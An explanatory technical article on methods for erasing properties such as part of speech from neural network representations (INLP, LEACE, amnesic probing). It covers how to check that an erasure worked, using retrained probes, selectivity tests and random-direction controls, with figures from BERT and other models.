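# Controls for removing information from neural representations: random-direction removal and selectivity tests with retraining

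## What can go wrong when information is removed from a representation?

Erasure is an edit to a neural network's internal representations that is meant to delete the information about one property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and leave everything else alone. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, delete a property, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output gets worse. If it does, the network apparently needed the property. But that inference depends on the quality of the edit, which can miss part of its target, destroy other information, or worsen the output simply by being large.

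### Representations, probes and directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes the list to the next layer. This list is the token's representation at that layer. In BERT-base, a Google language model used in much of the work on erasure, the list has 768 numbers, so a representation is a point in 768-dimensional space. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

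To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation as input and predicts a property that human annotators have already labelled. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the representation, W is a matrix with one row per class and b is a list of constants, and it picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single row is enough, and the sign of the score determines the class. Each row of W defines a direction in the space, and the score for a class depends on h only through how far h extends along that direction.

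Take an invented network whose representations have three numbers, and suppose that a linear probe tells nouns from verbs by the sign of 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. Its direction is q = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. For the word h = (2, 1, 3) the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the probe answers "noun". To erase what the probe reads, subtract from h the part that lies along q:

h − 2q = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

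The score is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the same subtraction brings the score of every other word to 0 as well.

To remove several directions at once, choose an orthonormal basis for them (vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other) and write these as the columns of a matrix Q. The edit is then multiplication by

P = I − QQᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Qᵀh measures how much of h lies along each unwanted direction, Q turns those amounts back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector away. In the example P has the rows (0.64, −0.48, 0), (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Of all the points that the probe would score as zero, this projection picks the one closest to the original, which is why it counts as a gentle edit. But it does have a cost. The network can no longer read h₁ or h₂ separately, because the only thing left of the pair is the combination 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂.

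### Present in the representation, but in use?

A probe that scores well shows that the information can be read from the representation, but not that the network uses it. Researchers train the probe after the network, and Belinkov points out that the network's own task plays no part in that second step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

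In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these models with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, compared with 80 to 83 per cent for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, the simplest model's tense accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent when it started from random word vectors instead. The models are small and of an older design than BERT, but one clear case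 is enough to show that a model does not necessarily rely on information a probe can find in it.

Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), whose work Belinkov's review describes, used a probe's gradients to slightly adjust the representations inside a language model, and the model got better on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed information. They reason that if a model uses a property Z for a task T, removing Z should make the model worse at T, and that if the removal has little or no effect, Z was not contributing much. The second inference is less reliable, since a model may hold the same information in more than one place. Amnesic probing also requires an ordinary probe that can predict Z from the representation, because otherwise there is nothing to remove.

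### Iterative nullspace projection

The experiment needs a method of erasure that leaves the network itself as it was. An older approach, adversarial training, retrains the network until a competing classifier can no longer find the property, and what comes out is a different network from the one under study. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced to remove gender from word vectors. The nullspace of a matrix W is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0, in other words everything in which a classifier with the weights W sees no difference. INLP works as follows:

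1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project all representations onto the classifier's nullspace, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations. It will often still beat guessing, because several directions can each carry part of the same information.
4. Project out the new classifier's directions too, and carry on until a newly trained classifier does about as well as one that always names the most common class.

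In the three-number example, suppose that h₃ also tends to be higher for nouns than for verbs. After q is removed, the original probe can no longer separate nouns from verbs, but a newly trained one will learn the direction (0, 0, 1) and do better than chance. A second round removes that direction too, turning (0.8, −0.6, 3) into (0.8, −0.6, 0) and leaving one of the three original dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that classifiers from different rounds are orthogonal, so the procedure is equivalent to a single projection P = I − QQᵀ, where Q spans the directions from all rounds. They call the end state linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the property better than guessing the majority class. In practice the stopping rule is approximate. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the latest classifier came within one percentage point of majority accuracy on held-out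 data.

INLP searches only for linear information, so Ravfogel and colleagues expected nonlinear information to remain. In the original test on gender in word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. INLP also uses up dimensions quickly, because each round can remove as many directions as the property has classes. Later methods remove fewer dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable linear guarding from one projection based on class means, and LEACE computes a minimal edit in closed form.

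### The BERT experiment

BERT learned from text with some of the words hidden, by predicting the hidden words from their context. Elazar and colleagues wanted to know which grammatical properties it draws on when it predicts a word. In their main experiments they treated all of BERT's layers as one block and edited only the final representation, just before the matrix that converts it into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. (In further runs they edited earlier layers and let the remaining layers process the result.)

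They erased six properties, one at a time. Three concern a word's grammatical role: its coarse part of speech, its fine-grained part of speech (which separates singular from plural nouns, for example), and its dependency label, which is its relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The other three are named-entity type, which marks names of people, places and so on, whether a phrase starts at the word, and whether one ends there. They took the labels from two annotated collections of English text and used 100,000 random tokens for training.

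Elazar and colleagues used two measures of the edit's effect on BERT. The first, word-prediction accuracy, is the share of cases in which BERT's top choice is the correct word. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full probability distributions before and after the edit, p and p̃, by summing p(w) log(p(w)/p̃(w)) over all words w. It is zero when the edit leaves the distribution unchanged, and it detects changes in the probabilities of other words even when the top choice stays the same.

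They also ran every experiment in two settings. In the non-masked setting, BERT has the word in its input and only has to reproduce it, which it does about 94 per cent of the time. In the masked setting, a placeholder replaces the word and BERT has to infer it from context, which it does correctly about 57 per cent of the time. Most probing studies use non-masked representations, whereas BERT was trained on masked words, and a property could matter in one setting but not in the other.

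| Property | Classes | Majority class (%) | Probe accuracy before the edit, non-masked / masked (%) | Directions removed, non-masked / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 11.4 | 76.0 / 71.2 | 738 / 820 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 13.2 | 89.5 / 78.3 | 585 / 675 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 31.8 | 92.3 / 84.4 | 264 / 240 |
| Named-entity type | 19 | 86.1 | 93.5 / 90.7 | 133 / 95 |
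| Phrase start | 2 | 59.3 | 85.1 / 85.5 | 36 / 35 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 58.5 | 83.1 / 83.2 | 22 / 52 |

The last column overstates the loss of dimensions in at least one case, because it gives 820 directions for a space that has only 768 dimensions. For properties with many classes, the figure is the number of rounds times the number of classes, and those directions need not all be independent. The column is still a rough guide to how much the six edits differ. Removing dependency labels takes away most of the space, while removing phrase boundaries takes away only a few per cent.

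### Three rival explanations

Erasing coarse part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy in the non-masked setting from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. BERT may well use part of speech to predict words, but this drop alone is not enough to establish that.

Some of the information may survive the edit. A drop in accuracy would then understate how much BERT depends on the property, and an unchanged accuracy would be almost no evidence that BERT doesn't use it. The control is to train a new probe on the edited representations, and preferably a nonlinear one too. Rerunning the old probe can't detect surviving information, because the projection always makes its scores constant. In the three-number example, the original probe could no longer separate nouns from verbs after one round, even though h₃ still separated them.

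The edit may also have removed some other feature that BERT was relying on. INLP's classifiers use any feature that helps them predict the label. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its syntactic function. In the invented network, suppose that a later layer reads sentence position from h₁. After the projection, the first coordinate is 0.64h₁ − 0.48h₂, which for the word above is 0.8 instead of 2. The later layer now gets the wrong position, an error that has nothing to do with nouns and verbs.

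To test for such collateral damage, Elazar and colleagues restore the removed property. They attach to each edited representation a vector of 32 numbers that encodes the word's true label, then retrain the output step together with these vectors while the rest of BERT stays frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop; if accuracy stays low, the edit removed more than the property. Probing the edited representations for other properties checks more directly whether those are intact.

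Finally, removing the same number of other directions might have done just as much harm. A representation that loses 264 of its 768 directions has less room for information of every kind. So Elazar and colleagues also projected out an equal number of random directions and measured the damage again. If this does as much harm as the original removal, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

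None of these controls can replace another. A feature that correlates with part of speech will tend to lie along the directions that INLP removes, while a small random edit will mostly leave it intact. An INLP edit can therefore do far more harm than a random one even when the harm comes from losing the correlated feature. Neither comparison shows whether the representation still encodes the property.

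Elazar and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether networks represent properties like part of speech separately from everything else. If BERT stores part of speech and word meaning in overlapping directions, no projection can delete one and leave the other intact. The experimenter then removes at best an approximation of the property, whatever controls are used.

### Three meanings of "selectivity"

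Papers on probing and erasure use the word "selectivity" in three senses. The oldest describes probes, not edits. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suspected that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer off the representation. To measure this, they built a nonsense task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. A word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the nonsense task.

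On representations from ELMo, a language model that came before BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got much of its score by memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a version of the selectivity measure to recent language models, with shuffled labels in place of random tags.

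Elazar and colleagues argue that this control does not suit amnesic probing. The nonsense task rewards memorizing individual words, so erasing the information its probe uses would erase word identity, and a model can hardly predict words without that. The resulting drop in accuracy would be little evidence of whether the erasure of part of speech was sound. In what they call the selectivity control, they restore the property using its true labels, retrain the output step, and check whether performance recovers.

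Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use "selectivity" to mean the preservation of properties that the edit should not touch. They say they follow Elazar and colleagues, and the discussion in *Amnesic Probing* does describe selectivity as keeping the rest of the representation intact. But Canby and colleagues measure it differently, by training separate "validation probes" on data not used to build the edit and comparing the probes' outputs before and after the edit.

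Canby and colleagues consider the sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the edit targets the grammatical number of "boy" and should leave the number of "keys" unchanged. They score selectivity as 1 − δ/m, where δ is the total variation distance between the validation probe's distributions for "keys" before and after the edit (half the sum of the absolute differences), and m is the largest value δ could take. Suppose the probe gives "keys" a 0.9 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.6 after it. Then δ is 0.3, m is 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.67, where 1 would mean no change. They also score completeness, which is how thoroughly the edit changed the target property.

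The test with true labels and the validation probes can give conflicting results for the same edit. If an edit removes the number of "keys" but the model never needed it to choose the verb, restoring the number of "boy" may bring performance back fully. The validation probe would still show heavy damage. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that even after a full recovery, the edit may have removed unrelated properties.

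## Is the target information gone after the edit?

After projection, the probe that supplied the directions predicts the same class for every word, because only its constants b still affect its output. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether the edit worked. The check is to train a new probe on edited representations with the original labels, then test it on edited representations of words that were not used to build the edit or train the new probe. If the new probe does better than a guess that ignores the representation, some of the information is still there.

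In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training on small recurrent networks that processed Twitter messages. In one task, the network learned to predict whether an emoji removed from a message was positive or negative, while a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race from the network's representation. The training pushed the network towards representations on which the adversary failed. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

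After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Elazar and Goldberg then kept the network fixed and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages. It reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on messages that the adversarial training had not used. In three other combinations of task and attribute (race, gender or age), the adversary again ended near 50 per cent, while the new classifier reached between 57.3 and 63.1 per cent. Classifiers did better on networks trained without an adversary, reaching between 59.4 and 71.5 per cent, so adversarial training had removed some of the information. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, removed more of it but not all.

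### Why INLP needs so many rounds

INLP refits its classifier each round, and the refitted classifier typically keeps succeeding for many rounds. To see why, suppose a representation has two features, h₁ and h₂. On h₁, the averages for nouns and verbs are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 2. On h₂, the averages are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Both features are normally distributed and, within each class, independent.

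The best linear classifier weights each feature by its difference in means divided by its variance, which gives the direction (4/4, 2/1) = (1, 2). It is right about 92 per cent of the time. Projecting out (1, 2) leaves only the direction (2, −1), along which the means still differ by 2·4 − 1·2 = 6, with a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1. A refitted classifier is right 77 per cent of the time. INLP would have to remove this direction too, which would leave nothing of the representation.

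Projecting out the difference between the class means, (4, 2), instead leaves the direction (1, −2). The means differ along it by 1·4 − 2·2 = 0, so a new linear classifier learns nothing. Removing one direction is therefore enough in this example, if it is the mean difference rather than the direction the best classifier used. A classifier gives more weight to features that separate the classes well relative to their spread, so removing its direction can leave much of a large, noisy difference in place. The example uses exact means and variances, so this leftover difference is not due to small samples. In a space with hundreds of dimensions and many different spreads, each round of INLP removes part of the mean difference and leaves a remainder for the next. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* therefore removes the direction μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference between the two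 class means.

The same gap appears in recent language models. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. They erased the distinction with INLP and with RLACE, which trains a projection against a classifier trained to recover the property. Their measure is AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

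| Model | AUC before erasure | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Thirty-two rounds of INLP on Qwen2-7B left much of the correctness signal in place, so unchanged answers after that edit would not show that the model doesn't use correctness. Cho and colleagues point out that for a property with two values, removing one direction is in theory always enough to defeat linear probes, whether the model's own mechanism uses one dimension or eight. The RLACE column therefore doesn't prove that correctness occupies a single dimension.

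### The equal-means theorem

What happened with (4, 2) is an instance of a general result. *LEACE* (2023) defines linear guardedness by a probe's loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. A representation X linearly guards a property Z if no predictor of the form WX + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probes, is one of these. The theorem is that X linearly guards Z exactly when every class has the same mean:

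E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

This is equivalent to zero covariance between every component of X and every class label.

If the class means are all equal, no linear probe can do better than the best constant predictor under a convex loss. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises the average of a convex loss. Replacing a linear probe's predictions within each class with that class's average prediction, W·E[X | Z = i] + b, therefore never raises its expected loss. When the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class, so the replacement is a constant predictor that does at least as well as the probe.

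Conversely, the constant predictor that outputs the class frequencies pᵢ can be optimal only if the class means are equal. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the expected loss at this predictor with respect to the weights for class i is pᵢ(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]). If a class mean differs from the overall mean, this gradient is nonzero, and a small step in W against the gradient lowers the loss.

An eraser that equalises the class means on its fitting data guarantees that a linear probe trained and tested on the same data will do no better than chance. Complete linear erasure is therefore easy to achieve on that data, so this common check is uninformative. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings (representations that a network outputs for reuse) of celebrity photographs, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high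 cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, where the estimated means no longer match perfectly, each model's average AUC was between 0.538 and 0.554, a small leak that only held-out data could reveal.

The theorem is also limited to loss, while researchers usually report accuracy. If, after an edit, every noun has the value 0 on some coordinate, while 90 per cent of verbs have the value 1 and the rest have −9, both class means are 0. A probe trained with cross-entropy can then do no better than a constant. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies all the nouns and 90 per cent of the verbs correctly, which gives 95 per cent accuracy on an evenly mixed sample. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* acknowledges a milder form of this weakness in mean projection, where a few outliers can pull a class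 mean away from most of the class. Real representations are unlikely to be this lopsided, but where outliers are a concern, a probe whose training objective is less sensitive to them is worth trying.

### What a linear probe cannot find

Equal class means protect against linear probes but guarantee very little about nonlinear ones. For example, if nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common, both classes have the mean (0, 0). The representation then linearly guards the distinction perfectly, and INLP would stop before its first removal. But the product h₁h₂ is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, so a probe with one hidden layer can learn this rule (exclusive or, or XOR) and classify every word correctly.

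On the celebrity photographs, held-out linear probes were barely above chance after LEACE, but small nonlinear networks still recovered the attributes with average AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903. INLP had left a similar gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers for gender in word vectors.

How much this matters depends on what comes after the edit. *LEACE* justifies erasure by arguing that a model can't use Z if no classifier in some family can predict Z better than a constant predictor, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. When the edit comes just before BERT's output matrix, a linear probe is a fair match for most of the remaining computation. When it comes in the third layer, nine more nonlinear layers follow, any of which might compute something like h₁h₂. A test with only linear probes is then weak evidence of what the rest of the network can recover.

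Nonlinear probes sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an edit after which probes with hidden layers dropped to chance, while a support vector machine with a radial kernel (a classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries) still reached about 80 per cent accuracy. When a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the probes with hidden layers did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had survived the edit, and the first set of probes had failed because they were hard to train. The paper's evaluation now takes the highest accuracy from ten classifiers, three neural networks and seven support vector machines. That seems sensible, because if even one classifier can recover the information, it is still there.

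No nonlinear method has a guarantee as clean as the equal-means theorem. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls nonlinear erasure a largely open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing methods offer only limited assurance of complete erasure. For now, describing the information as "gone" usually means that the probes researchers tried did not detect it.

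### Information that needs a second variable

Even a perfect probe can miss information when it is given only the edited representation. In the XOR example, suppose an edit deletes h₂ and keeps h₁. Half the nouns and half the verbs have h₁ = 1, so no probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using h₁ alone. But anything that gets h₂ from elsewhere can recover the class by combining it with h₁. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning that the edited representation still carries information about a property Z among cases that share a value of another variable W.

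The demonstration uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where W is a collapsed lung and Z is a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best attack on held-out embeddings reached 0.804, which is lower than the AUC from the diagnosis alone. By both of these common audits, the embeddings contain no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides.

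He and colleagues then gave the attacker the diagnosis and scored it only on comparisons between images with the same diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.771 (95 per cent interval 0.744 to 0.797). A linear attacker reached only 0.606, so much of the leakage was nonlinear. Some linear leakage remained even when they fitted LEACE on the released embeddings themselves, where its guarantee then held exactly, with linear AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. These results cover one pair of attributes from one hospital, and only 34 images per test fold showed a tube without a collapsed lung. But the celebrity photographs gave the same result, with LEACE leaving at least 91.5 per cent of the conditional leakage in place for every model.

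Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 per cent of those without. Suppose also that one coordinate of the edited embedding equals 5W − 3Z, where W is 1 if the patient has a collapsed lung, Z is 1 if the patient has a tube, and both are otherwise 0. The coordinate averages 5·0.8 − 3 = 1 for patients with a tube and 5·0.2 = 1 for patients without one. The means are equal, so the coordinate linearly guards Z. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate is 3 lower for those with a tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can work out Z from the coordinate.

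If the edit instead removed the tube's effect within each diagnosis, the coordinate would be 5W, and the overall means would differ again, at 4 and 1. He and colleagues prove that when W and Z are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each value of W without also destroying the linear signal for W.

They wrote about sharing medical data, but the problem also applies to amnesic probing, because a language model often has access to W. Later layers combine the edited representation of one token with the representations of neighbouring tokens, which may well supply W. Where there is a likely candidate for W, the refitted probe should receive it as an additional input and be scored separately for each of its values. Nobody can test every possible W, so the check will miss leaks that depend on an untested variable.

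### Should the judging probe be retrained?

A probe retrained after the edit can adapt to the edited representations, but the language model can't, because amnesic probing leaves its weights unchanged. Canby and colleagues conclude that the probe used to evaluate the edit shouldn't be retrained either. They argue that the test should be about whether the model already uses the property, and that a classifier's ability to learn to recover it from edited representations doesn't show this. Their validation probes are trained only on unedited representations and stay frozen during the test. These probes are also trained on different sentences from the probes that guide the edit, so the edit doesn't automatically make them fail.

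The two kinds of probe also need different targets. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, 69.8 per cent of the subjects are singular. A probe trained on representations with no information about number would learn to assign "singular" a probability of about 0.7, and would be right 69.8 per cent of the time. Canby and colleagues accept this label distribution as the target in privacy applications, where an attacker can train on the edited data. For a frozen model they want the uniform distribution, 0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, because an edited representation should no longer favour either value.

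Canby and colleagues measure completeness for removals as 1 − (k/(k−1))·δ, where k is the number of classes and δ is the total variation distance between the probe's output and the uniform distribution. If a two-class probe outputs 0.7 and 0.3, δ is 0.2 and completeness is 1 − 2·0.2 = 0.6, as if a good part of the information had survived. But a probe could give that same output for every sentence, in which case it reveals nothing about any of them. They see no reason for a frozen probe to output the label distribution, but this is less obvious than they suggest, since they trained their probes on data with the same imbalance, and a probe's output when the signal is missing depends on its constants and on where the edited points lie.

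This is part of a larger objection that Canby and colleagues raise themselves. Every subject noun in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so a representation with number erased corresponds to no real input. Frozen probes may do badly on such representations merely because they differ from the probes' training data. INLP and RLACE had low completeness on this measure, and Canby and colleagues consider this distribution shift a natural explanation, though they blame the idea of a "nullified" representation more than the probes.

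An edit that rotated every representation by a right angle would destroy no information, and a refitted probe would do as well as before. A frozen probe would fail because it would read the wrong directions. The frozen language model would fail for the same reason. This supports Canby and colleagues, because the refitted probe would be finding information that the model can't use. However, a frozen probe is a good stand-in for the model only if both read the property in the same way. They were trained on different objectives, so an edit can stop the probe from reading the information while leaving the model able to use it.

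Refitted probes can also raise false alarms. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines attempts to make image classifiers forget a class, and trains linear probes to test whether the class is still recognisable in their representations. The probe identified images of the forgotten class 98.2 per cent of the time in the original model, and 45.1 per cent of the time in the retrained model that serves as the benchmark for successful forgetting. General-purpose features can evidently help identify a class even when nothing specifically requires the model to represent it. A refitted probe's score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is not always zero recovery.

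A refitted probe tests whether anything allowed to learn from the edited representations can still extract the property, while a frozen probe tests whether something trained on ordinary representations can. For amnesic probing, the refitted probe is more useful when it fails than when it succeeds. If a family of probes at least as flexible as the rest of the network can't extract the property, the frozen network shouldn't be able to either, leaving aside conditional leakage and probes that were merely hard to train. If the refitted probe succeeds, the erasure was incomplete, but the model may not use what survived. The case for frozen probes no longer applies once researchers retrain the output step, as in the control that restores the true labels, because the network can then learn from edited representations.

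### Accuracy below the majority class

After an edit, probes sometimes score worse than a guess that always names the most common class, but this isn't a sign of especially thorough erasure. If two classes are equally common and a probe is right 30 per cent of the time, swapping its answers makes it right 70 per cent of the time, so the information is still there. Cho and colleagues found a case of this kind without any erasure. Probes trained on one set of questions had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, yet a probe refitted on that dataset reached 0.99. The signal was strong but lay almost at right angles to the direction the old probe used.

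With unequal classes, a probe can score below the majority rate and still be informative without any swapping. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences have singular subjects and 30 have plural subjects, and a probe labels 25 of the plurals and 30 of the singulars as plural. It is right in 25 + 40 = 65 cases, fewer than the 70 from always predicting "singular". But it labels 83 per cent of the plurals as plural and only 43 per cent of the singulars, so its predictions clearly depend on grammatical number.

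The probe used to build the edit can score even lower, simply because its output is now the constant b. If b favours the plural, the probe's accuracy on these sentences is 30 per cent. For a refitted probe, a held-out score below the majority rate usually points to overfitting or to a training set with a different balance of classes, because the probe could have matched the majority rate by ignoring its input. Accuracy for each class, or AUC, makes these cases easier to tell apart. It also helps to compare the probe's held-out loss with that of the best constant predictor, which is the quantity the equal-means theorem is about.

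## Would removing random directions do the same damage?

Even if refitted probes confirm that part of speech is gone from BERT's final representation, the size of the edit alone may account for the drop in accuracy. Elazar and colleagues ran the random-direction control alongside each INLP edit, as follows:

1. Count the directions that the real edit removed, and call this number k.
2. Draw k random vectors with as many coordinates as the representation has.
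3. Find an orthonormal basis Q for the space that these vectors span, and build the projection P = I − QQᵀ, as for the real edit.
4. Apply P to the same test representations, run the rest of the network, and measure accuracy and Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. Compare the results with those of the real edit and of the unedited network.

If accuracy is higher after the random removal than after the real one, Elazar and colleagues conclude that the real edit removed directions that matter for the task. If it isn't, they see no evidence that the model uses the property. The first version of their paper, *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, made the stronger claim that the property is then not significant for the task.

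The weaker wording is correct. Suppose losing a property would by itself lower a network's accuracy by 5 points, but INLP has to remove so many directions to erase it that any edit of that size lowers accuracy by 80 points. INLP and random removal will then do about the same damage, even though the network uses the property. The positive conclusion applies only to the removed directions, which may also carry correlated features.

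### How much does a random removal take away?

Let d be the number of dimensions, and let v be a fixed vector of length 1, such as a direction along which a network encodes grammatical number. The part of v that lies in the random subspace has squared length vᵀQQᵀv. All orientations of the subspace are equally likely, so the expected value of this quantity is the same for every v, including the d coordinate axes. Summing the quantity over the axes gives the trace of QQᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is always k because QQᵀ projects onto k dimensions. The d equal expectations therefore sum to k, so each is k/d. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time* (2017) uses the same trace argument for a simpler edit that keeps k randomly chosen coordinates.

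In matrix form, the expected value of QQᵀ is (k/d)I. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, their total variance is the trace of Σ. The random edit removes the trace of ΣQQᵀ, which is therefore k/d of the total on average, even if a few directions contain most of the variance.

A single draw of k random directions usually removes close to the average share, k/d, of a vector's squared length. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random unit vector onto a fixed subspace, such as the one spanned by the first k axes. The share is therefore the sum of k squared coordinates of a random unit vector, which has a standard deviation of √(2k(d−k)/(d²(d+2))). *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) states that the probability of landing far from k/d shrinks exponentially with k.

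For BERT, with d = 768, removing 36 random directions reduces any fixed direction's squared length by 4.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Removing 264 reduces it by 34.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and removing 738 reduces it by 96.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

BERT's answers hardly change when random removal takes away a third of every direction. BERT's last step gives each word in the vocabulary the score w·h + b, where w is a vector and b a constant belonging to that word. After a random projection, w·h becomes (1 − k/d)(w·h) on average. Because this factor is the same for every word, the order of the products mostly stays the same. Each draw also adds an error that differs from word to word. Divided by 1 − k/d, and in units of the length of w times the length of h, the error has a standard deviation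 of roughly √(k/(d(d−k))). That is 0.008 for 36 directions, 0.026 for 264, 0.065 for 585 and 0.18 for 738. The damage should therefore build up slowly at first and then very fast as k approaches d.

### Drawing the vectors

This derivation depends on the subspace having no preferred orientation, and careless sampling can give it one. Elazar and colleagues write only that they generate "random vectors from a uniform distribution", without giving a range. *All in the Corners* explains that choosing directions with equal probability requires a spherically symmetric distribution. If each coordinate is uniform, the vectors fill a cube instead. In two dimensions, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, a vector is twice as likely to fall in a narrow wedge around a diagonal as in an equally narrow wedge around an axis.

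If the range is centred on zero, this is almost harmless for the control. Flipping the sign of a coordinate or swapping two coordinates doesn't change the distribution, and the only symmetric matrices unchanged by all such flips and swaps are multiples of the identity. The expected value of QQᵀ is therefore still exactly (k/d)I, and only the variation between draws can differ.

A range from 0 to 1 is worse because it makes every coordinate positive. In 768 dimensions, nearly every such vector lies about 30 degrees from the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), and the average of 36 of them points almost exactly along it. Each draw would therefore remove about 99 per cent or more of the squared length along the diagonal, but an average of only about 4.6 per cent in the directions at right angles to it. How much this distorts the control depends on what information the network encodes along the diagonal.

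Drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero avoids the problem. The joint density then depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. *Generating random directions* recommends a method based on this symmetry, and SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function that returns uniformly distributed directions.

### Random and real removal in BERT

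In the non-masked setting, BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94.12 per cent on the data for the first three properties below and 94.00 per cent on the data for the other three.

| Property | Directions removed | Share of the 768 dimensions (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) | Accuracy after INLP (%) | Divergence, random / INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 96.1 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 8.11 / 8.53 |
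| Fine part of speech | 585 | 76.2 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 4.61 / 7.63 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 34.4 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 0.36 / 3.21 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 17.3 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 0.08 / 1.24 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 4.7 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 2.9 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

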